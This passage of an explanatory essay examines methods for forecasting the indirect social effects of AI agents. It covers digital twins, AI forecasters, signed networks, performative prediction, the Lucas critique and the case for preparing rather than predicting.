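A scenario can explain how something might happen in more detail than a futures wheel. For example, if thousands of household agents all charge batteries when electricity is cheap, they can cause a surge in demand. But the scenarios are exploratory. They can show a grid operator what to monitor, but they don't estimate how likely it is. They also focus on how agents respond to one another, whereas most of the effects observed so far, in hiring, on Stack Overflow and at arXiv, came from how people responded.

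### Simulated people and societies

A simulated society replaces the people in a scenario with AI models. Researchers describe each person to a language model, perhaps giving an age, a job and earlier survey answers, and ask it to respond as that person would. They can then let hundreds of these simulated people interact, introduce a change such as free agents that write job applications, and record what happens. They can also run the same society without the change to get a counterfactual, which no real labour market can provide.

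The results are only useful if the characters respond as people do. The most encouraging evidence comes from studies of "digital twins", which are models given a lot of information about one real person. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) reviews the main tests. Joon Park and colleagues interviewed about 1,000 people and built a twin of each. The twins predicted people's answers to a large social survey 85% as accurately as the people matched their own answers when they retook it two weeks later. Olivier Toubia and colleagues got 88% on behavioural economics experiments with twins of about 2,000 people.

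*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) reports on digital twins, which are models given personal information about real people so that they can answer as those people would. In a large set of tests, the twins' answers had an average correlation of only 0.20 with the real people's answers. They were only slightly more accurate than the answers the same model gave without the personal information.

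These findings are compatible, because a model can score well with little information about individuals. Suppose 80% of people answer yes to a question, and 90% of people give the same answer when asked again. A model that predicts yes for everyone is right 80% of the time, which is 89% of the rate at which people match their own earlier answers. Interviews may well have given Park's twins real information about individuals, but the percentage alone doesn't show how much.

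#### Simulated experiments

Simulated experiments are more relevant than simulated surveys to forecasting the effects of agents, because forecasters need to know how people respond to a change. Luke Hewitt and colleagues compared language models' predictions with the real effects in 70 survey experiments and found a correlation of about 0.85. Ziyan Cui and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.5 across 156 studies in psychology and management. In both cases the models exaggerated the size of the effects.

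In Cui's tests, models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, but they also produced significant effects in up to 83% of cases where the original study found none. If one model had both rates, a significant simulated effect would be almost no evidence that the effect was real. On sensitive topics such as race and gender, the share of effects reproduced fell from 77% to 42%.

Simulated people also resemble one another too much. *Assessing the Human-Likeness of LLM-Driven Digital Twins* (2025) found that digital twins' answers about trust in health care clustered more tightly around the middle than real people's did. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) argues that richer descriptions of people don't make models reproduce individuals faithfully.

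This could seriously distort a forecast of a cascade. Suppose applications per vacancy rise by 10 a month, from 50 to 400, and each employer stops asking for cover letters when applications pass its own limit. If real employers' limits are spread evenly between 50 and 400, the change takes almost three years. If simulated employers all have limits between 190 and 210, it takes two months. The average limits are similar, but the simulation would show a sudden collapse when the real change would be gradual.

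#### Whether a match carries over to a new situation

The main objection to simulated societies is that a model's success with known situations may not extend to new ones. If its training data described a famous experiment, or others like it, a model can reproduce the result without being able to predict how people would behave in circumstances nobody has written about. Hullman and colleagues note that one review included 53 studies comparing models with human participants, and that only the study by Hewitt's team tested the models on new scenarios.

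Statisticians can correct a simulation if they have some real responses. The basic formula is

corrected average = simulated average + (real average − simulated average for the same people)

Suppose 60% of 10,000 simulated employers drop the cover letter. Researchers also survey 200 real employers and find that 40% have dropped it, compared with 55% of their simulated counterparts. The simulated figure for this group is 15 points too high, so the corrected estimate for the full simulation is 60 − 15 = 45%. Hullman and colleagues favour this approach for research that has to support firm conclusions, because it can remove the model's bias if its assumptions hold. However, it can't predict an effect that has not begun, because researchers can't yet survey employers in a labour market where every applicant has an agent.

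The tests also mostly examine simulated people one at a time, whereas in a simulated society they respond to one another's mistakes. If simulated employers are slightly too quick to ignore applicants' letters, simulated applicants will send too many, and the employers will then react to a number of letters that is partly an artefact of the simulation. No study appears to have simulated a whole society's future and later compared the predicted indirect effects with what happened.

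### AI systems as forecasters

A forecaster can also ask an AI system what will happen instead of simulating people. AI systems have become very good at questions that will have a definite answer in the near future. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically level with superforecasters on the institute's own test. Some of the test's questions are about data series, such as economic statistics and share prices, and others come from prediction markets, where people bet on events.

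Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts date from a single round in 2024. Good Judgment has a commercial interest here because it sells the forecasts of human superforecasters, but the Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges the same weakness and planned a new round for autumn 2026.

A live contest avoids that problem. The website Metaculus regularly sets AI forecasters against ten professionals on the same questions. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), the professionals beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a margin that could easily be chance, though four of the ten professionals beat every individual AI system. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had won by 20 points.

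It is less clear how much of this skill would carry over to higher-order effects. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of ForecastBench's market questions, points out that the forecasters were given the current market price. Of 527 forecasters on the leaderboard, 442 did worse than the price, and none reliably did better. Forecasters would have no price to copy when predicting how referrals will change the makeup of a profession, because nobody trades on that question.

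Researchers could test AI systems by having them forecast past social changes, but the outcomes may have leaked into the models' training data or search results. *AI forecasting in 2026* gives this as its reason for distrusting studies that claim AI has beaten superforecasters on questions that had already been resolved.

In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the blogger Scott Alexander asked two AI forecasters whether the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. They put the chance at 7% and 8.8%, and a human superforecaster put it at 5–10%. The agreement is only partly reassuring, because all three may have relied on the same evidence and share its errors. Alexander cautions that there is less data on how such systems handle long-term questions about whole societies.

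One of the two forecasts took five minutes and cost $8. At that price, an analyst could get a forecast for every link in a network of employers, applicants and job boards, which would be far too expensive with human experts. The forecasts might help estimate the unknown link strengths that many of a signed network's predictions depend on.

### Which methods researchers have scored on indirect effects

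| Method | What researchers have compared it with | Scored on indirect effects? |
|---|---|---|
| **Social scientists' forecasts** | Monthly social trends | No |
| **Expert panels** | Events and AI capabilities | Not separately |
| **Futures wheels and scenarios** | Experts' ratings, if anything | No |
| **Simulated people** | Survey answers and experiments | No, only on direct responses |
| **AI forecasters** | Statistics, prices and news events | Not separately |
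| **Signed networks** | Larger models, simulated ecosystems and past correlations | Yes, but mostly against other models |

Signed networks do best on this criterion, but only because ecologists have tried to score them and published the results, which were discouraging. They are also easier to score than scenarios, because the analyst must either predict the direction of each effect or admit that the signs don't determine it.

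Researchers could test all these methods on the same finished experiments, using ones whose results are not yet public. Suppose a job platform had offered agents to different shares of applicants in different cities. Before the platform published the results, social scientists, AI forecasters, simulated employers and a network analyst could each predict whether applicants without an agent had fared worse.

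One experiment would prove little, since a guess about the direction of an effect has an even chance of being right. A useful test would need dozens of effects. If a method had to get at least 15 of 20 directions right, guessing would pass only 2% of the time, but a method that is right 70% of the time would fail more often than not. With 50 effects and a pass mark of 33, guessing would still pass less than 2% of the time, and the 70% method would pass nearly 80% of the time.

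## Why societies may be harder to predict than ecosystems or bodies

A method that passed such a test could still fail on the next case. Past results are a good guide only while a system keeps working as it did, and people can change how they respond in ways that whelks and blood vessels can't. Forecasters of society face several problems in addition to one they share with ecologists, who often can't tell the direction of an indirect effect even when they know exactly which species eat which.

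### People react to forecasts

In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, the sociologist Robert Merton (1948) imagined a sound bank in 1932 that fails after a false rumour of insolvency makes depositors rush to withdraw their money. Merton called this a self-fulfilling prophecy, a belief that is false at first but leads people to make it true. With a "suicidal" prophecy, people's response stops it from coming true. Astronomers have neither problem, since predicting the return of Halley's comet doesn't change its orbit.

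A self-fulfilling prophecy is hard to expose. If a false rumour that a bank is insolvent starts a run that ruins it, whoever spread the rumour can point to the failed bank as proof. Predictions about AI could work the same way. If managers stop hiring juniors because they read that agents will soon do juniors' work, the fall in hiring would seem to confirm the prediction, even if the agents turn out to be bad at the work.

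Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. In a survey also called *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) trace the problem to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that any economic forecast with enough authority would change the economy and so invalidate itself. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied that a forecaster can allow for this effect by finding a forecast that equals the outcome it causes. They proved that such a forecast exists whenever small changes in the forecast never cause sudden jumps in the outcome.

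#### A forecast shortage of programming jobs

Suppose that, if nobody published a forecast, a country would have 40,000 more programming graduates than programming jobs in four years' time. Suppose also that for every 1,000 missing jobs in a published forecast, 500 students choose another subject. If *f* is the forecast shortage, the actual shortage is

40,000 − 0.5*f*

A forecast of 40,000 would be accurate if the forecaster kept it secret. Once published, it puts off 20,000 students, and the shortage is only 20,000. But a forecast of about 26,700 puts off 13,300 students and comes true. This is a stable point, where the forecast remains right after people have reacted to it. (Perdomo and colleagues define the term for predictive models. A model is stable if no other model would do better on the data that its own use produces.)

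A forecaster who doesn't know how strongly students react could publish the last actual figure each time. The table shows what happens if each missing job in the forecast deters half a student on average, and if it deters one and a half.

| Round | Forecast shortage (0.5) | Actual shortage (0.5) | Forecast shortage (1.5) | Actual shortage (1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 40,000 | 20,000 | 40,000 | 20,000 spare jobs |
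| **2** | 20,000 | 30,000 | 20,000 spare jobs | 70,000 |
| **3** | 30,000 | 25,000 | 70,000 | 65,000 spare jobs |
| **4** | 25,000 | 27,500 | 65,000 spare jobs | 137,500 |

The error halves every round with the weaker reaction but keeps growing with the stronger one, even though a stable forecast of 16,000 exists. Perdomo and colleagues prove a general version of this for models that their users repeatedly refit to new data. The process settles if people's reactions are weak enough and the measure of error is well behaved, but otherwise it may never settle. Even with the weaker reaction, the forecasts here improve slowly. The fourth forecast is the first to come within 10% of the outcome, and because each round takes as long as a degree, the forecaster publishes it 12 years after the initial one.

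American students have turned away from computer science. Enrolment in computer and information science fell by 12.4% at four-year colleges in autumn 2026, while total enrolment barely changed, according to the National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026). At the University of Tennessee, the number of computer science undergraduates rose every year from 291 in 2015 to 672 in 2024, then dropped to 555 a year later, MarketWatch (2026) reports. The national decline came as job postings for software developers fell, according to ABC News' *AI boom means everyone wants to dabble in computer science* (2026). Students may be reacting to the fall in postings, to predictions about AI, or to both, and the enrolment figures don't show which. Either way, an estimate of the number of programmers in 2030 based on extending the trend up to 2024 would already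 be too high.

#### Accurate forecasts that aren't useful

Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, gives the strongest reply to Morgenstern. He proves that a forecaster can always find forecasts that match outcomes on average, however people react, and can find them efficiently even if those reactions jump suddenly. But such forecasts can be useless. Suppose depositors believe whatever a rating agency publishes, so banks it expects to fail do fail, banks it calls safe survive, and half of those it gives a 50% chance of failure fail. If the agency gives every bank a 50% chance, its forecasts are right on average but don't help anyone pick out the banks that will fail. It would also be right if it called every bank safe, and then none would fail.

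Perdomo's method also needs many cases. The margin of error he guarantees shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, so cutting it to a tenth takes a hundred times as many. A hospital that predicts heart disease has thousands of patients to learn from, but AI agents will arrive in a country's legal profession only once.

Forecasters can also improve their scores by influencing what happens, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call steering. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a biased coin. Suppose the coin has a 70% chance of landing heads when the forecast is 50%, and each percentage point added to the forecast raises that chance by 0.2 points. A forecast of 75% is then exactly right. A forecast of 83% is too high, since the true chance is then only 77%, but its average squared error is slightly lower because the coin has become more predictable. Similarly, a company that sells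 agents could improve its record of predicting job losses by persuading employers to cut jobs.

#### Forecasts that prevent what they predict

Some forecasts are meant to help prevent what they predict. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) notes that doctors estimate a patient's risk of an illness partly so that they can prevent it. On a larger scale, according to Econlib, warnings of mass starvation in the twentieth century helped spur the advances in farming that made starvation unlikely. Similarly, a warning of a shortage of experts is more useful if it persuades firms to keep training juniors than if it proves correct.

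A successful warning, however, looks the same afterwards as a false alarm. Ecologists could tell them apart in the lake experiment only because a second lake, which they kept fertilising, did have a large algal bloom. Forecasters of society rarely have such a comparison, but they can publish two figures, one for what will happen if nobody responds and one for what they expect after people respond. In the programming example, those would be 40,000 and 26,700. Researchers could then check whether students responded as expected, which would be some evidence for the first figure too.

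### Past behaviour is a poor guide to new rules

In *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, the economist Robert Lucas (1976) raised an objection that applies even if nobody reads the forecast. Economists had used estimates of how consumers and firms behaved in the past to simulate new policies. Lucas argued that this behaviour depended on what people expected under the old policy, so a new policy would change the behaviour too.

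One of his examples is inflation. Sellers produce more when prices rise faster than they expected, because each of them mistakes part of the general rise for extra demand for their own goods. In simplified form,

extra output = *k* × (actual inflation − expected inflation)

If people expect 2% inflation and *k* is 0.5, inflation of 5% raises output by 1.5%. An economist who had seen only such surprises might advise a government to keep inflation at 5% permanently. But once everyone expects 5%, the extra output disappears.

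Employers on Freelancer.com similarly gave weight to well-tailored proposals when tailoring took effort, and gave them less once an AI tool could do it. A forecaster who measured how strongly proposals affected hiring in 2021, then used that figure to predict the effect of AI-written proposals, would have made the mistake Lucas described.

Lucas thought that people's responses could be predicted in some cases. He exempted most short-term forecasts from his critique, because people usually adapt slowly and forecasters can correct for their own recent errors. He also argued that economists could forecast responses to a policy that follows a rule people know and understand. If so, scientists' responses to arXiv's published limit of two papers a month should be easier to predict than people's responses when officials block internet addresses partway through a consultation. AI companies often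 release new features with little notice, which makes responses to them harder to predict.

*Are “Deep” Parameters Stable?* (Estrella and Fuhrer, 1999) tested the Lucas critique by comparing equations for US inflation and output on data from 1966 to 1997, a period when the Federal Reserve changed how it set interest rates. Some models that included people's expectations about the future, as Lucas recommended, appeared less stable across those changes than simple models based on past values. The simple models also fitted the data much better. Modelling people's reactions can therefore make a forecast worse if the modeller is wrong about how people form expectations.

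This gives simple models some support. However, Estrella and Fuhrer caution that a model that stayed stable through past changes may still fail under a new kind of change. The records used to test a model of hiring contain nothing that closely resembles the spread of AI agents.

### Agents change faster than the records

AI, the disturbance in this case, is also changing. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that the mathematician Terence Tao expected to resist AI for "several years at least". Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) point out in *Lessons from complex systems science for AI governance* that OpenAI's o3 model solved over 25% of them in late 2024, while earlier models had solved 2%.

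An improvement like this can change the arrows in a signed network. In 2025, a diagram of curl's security work would have shown bug reports mostly wasting the team's time. By April 2026, many of the reports were good, so an accurate diagram would have included a strong positive link from reports to security.

Large diagrams go out of date quickly. Suppose each link has a 5% chance of changing sign in a given year, independently of the others. A diagram with 20 links then has a 36% chance of getting through the year with no sign changes, while a forecast that relies on just two of those links has a 90% chance.

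Forecasters can also choose links that change slowly. Somebody had to read the reports to curl whether they were good or bad, and the team stayed small, so a forecast that it would be short of time was right in both years. The number of judges in a court and the time it takes to train a doctor also change slowly. But an institution can sometimes remove such a limit with one decision, for instance by letting software do the first reading. A forecaster who relies on a limit should therefore check who could change it and what would lead them to do so.

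### There is no untreated copy of society

Drug companies compare thousands of patients who took a drug with thousands who didn't, but there is no second United States without AI agents to use as a comparison. A forecast about the whole country can therefore be tested only once.

Researchers can make partial comparisons because new technology doesn't reach everyone at once. German Wikipedia, for example, could serve as a comparison for English Wikipedia, but only until Google introduced AI Overviews by default in Europe too. Slow effects, such as a decline in the number of people who write articles, may not appear until after the late adopters have the technology too.

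Comparisons between firms can also hide an effect that spreads beyond the firms that adopt agents. Suppose agents reduce junior hiring by 10% at adopters and by 4% at firms that haven't adopted them yet, because those firms expect to need fewer people soon. Comparing the two groups would suggest a reduction of about 6%, which understates the effect at adopters and misses the effect at the other firms. Comparing countries reduces this problem, since most employers recruit locally. But there are far fewer countries than firms, and those that adopt agents early probably differ from the rest in other ways, such as income.

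Governments could introduce a new rule or service in different regions on randomly chosen dates, which would help researchers measure its effects by comparing regions. But agents themselves would still arrive everywhere at about the same time.

### Parts that nobody listed

No method can predict an effect on something the analyst left out. At Northwestern University, for example, the number of new computer science majors has started to shrink, yet the department is so busy that its chair wants to hire three more professors. ABC News found that students of psychology, music and many other subjects were taking up AI courses. An analyst who looked only at how employers' hiring affects enrolment in the major could have predicted the fall but missed the demand from other students, and a university might then have cut its teaching staff.

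The law can have the same gap. The EU's AI Act defines systemic risk in terms of "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects". Kolt and colleagues object that this definition overlooks how unpredictably harm can spread between connected systems.

Measuring broad outcomes partly solves the problem. Researchers who studied the loss of India's vultures counted deaths from all causes instead of only deaths from rabies, so their estimate included deaths that the loss caused in ways nobody had listed. A government could similarly track the earnings of everyone who leaves school in a given year, instead of only those who enter jobs it considers exposed to AI. Broad measures can reveal that something unexpected is happening, but only after it has begun, and only if somebody has chosen the right outcome to measure.

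### Preparing instead of predicting

If forecasts are this unreliable, governments could concentrate on coping with whatever happens. Kolt and colleagues come close to this view. They argue that policymakers face "deep uncertainty" because nobody can reliably predict what AI systems will be able to do or what harm they will cause, and by the time anyone knows, it may be too late to intervene effectively. They want governments to be able to act early and on a large scale, to revise their rules as they learn more, and to act on incomplete evidence when a harm could spread quickly.

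Kolt and colleagues use the response to epidemics as their model. Closing a border works best before the disease has arrived, when officials know least about it. The case for acting can therefore weaken as evidence accumulates. Kolt and colleagues add that the harm from delay often multiplies, while the burden of precautions grows only additively.

That difference can decide whether precautions are worth taking, as an invented example shows. Suppose a harm costs €1 million in the first month and doubles every month, for a total of €63 million over six months. Precautions that would prevent it entirely cost €2 million a month, or €12 million in total. They are worth taking if the chance that the harm is real exceeds 12/63, or about 19%. If the harm instead stays at €1 million a month, it costs only €6 million in total, and the precautions aren't worth taking even if the harm is certain.

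A regulator would therefore need to judge both how likely a harm is and whether it will spread. The main objection to replacing prediction with resilience is that resilience also depends on such judgments. Nobody can prepare for everything, so choosing what to prepare for requires a forecast. Kolt and colleagues partly accept this objection, saying that policymakers need up-to-date information about the "current and anticipated capabilities" of AI.

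But some preparations need much less accurate forecasts than others. An office with plenty of spare screening capacity can clear a surge in days, whether agents, a recession or a new law caused it, so its managers don't need to know which links in a network are positive. But they have to pay for capacity that usually sits idle, and a government with a limited budget has to decide which offices should have it. A rough ranking of which services are most exposed may be enough for that decision.

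Rules that governments can easily revise have drawbacks too. Kolt and colleagues list the 2023 US executive order on AI among the frameworks that a government could adapt, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. An institution that has to react quickly to new evidence can also react quickly to pressure from the companies it regulates.

Adaptation works best when a harm appears quickly and people can reverse it, as with a flood of applications. It works badly for slow harms. In the invented profession where agents halve the number of new entrants, the total workforce barely changes at first, so an adaptive regulator would have little reason to act until a long shortage was unavoidable. Preventing the shortage would require predicting it while the workforce still looked normal.
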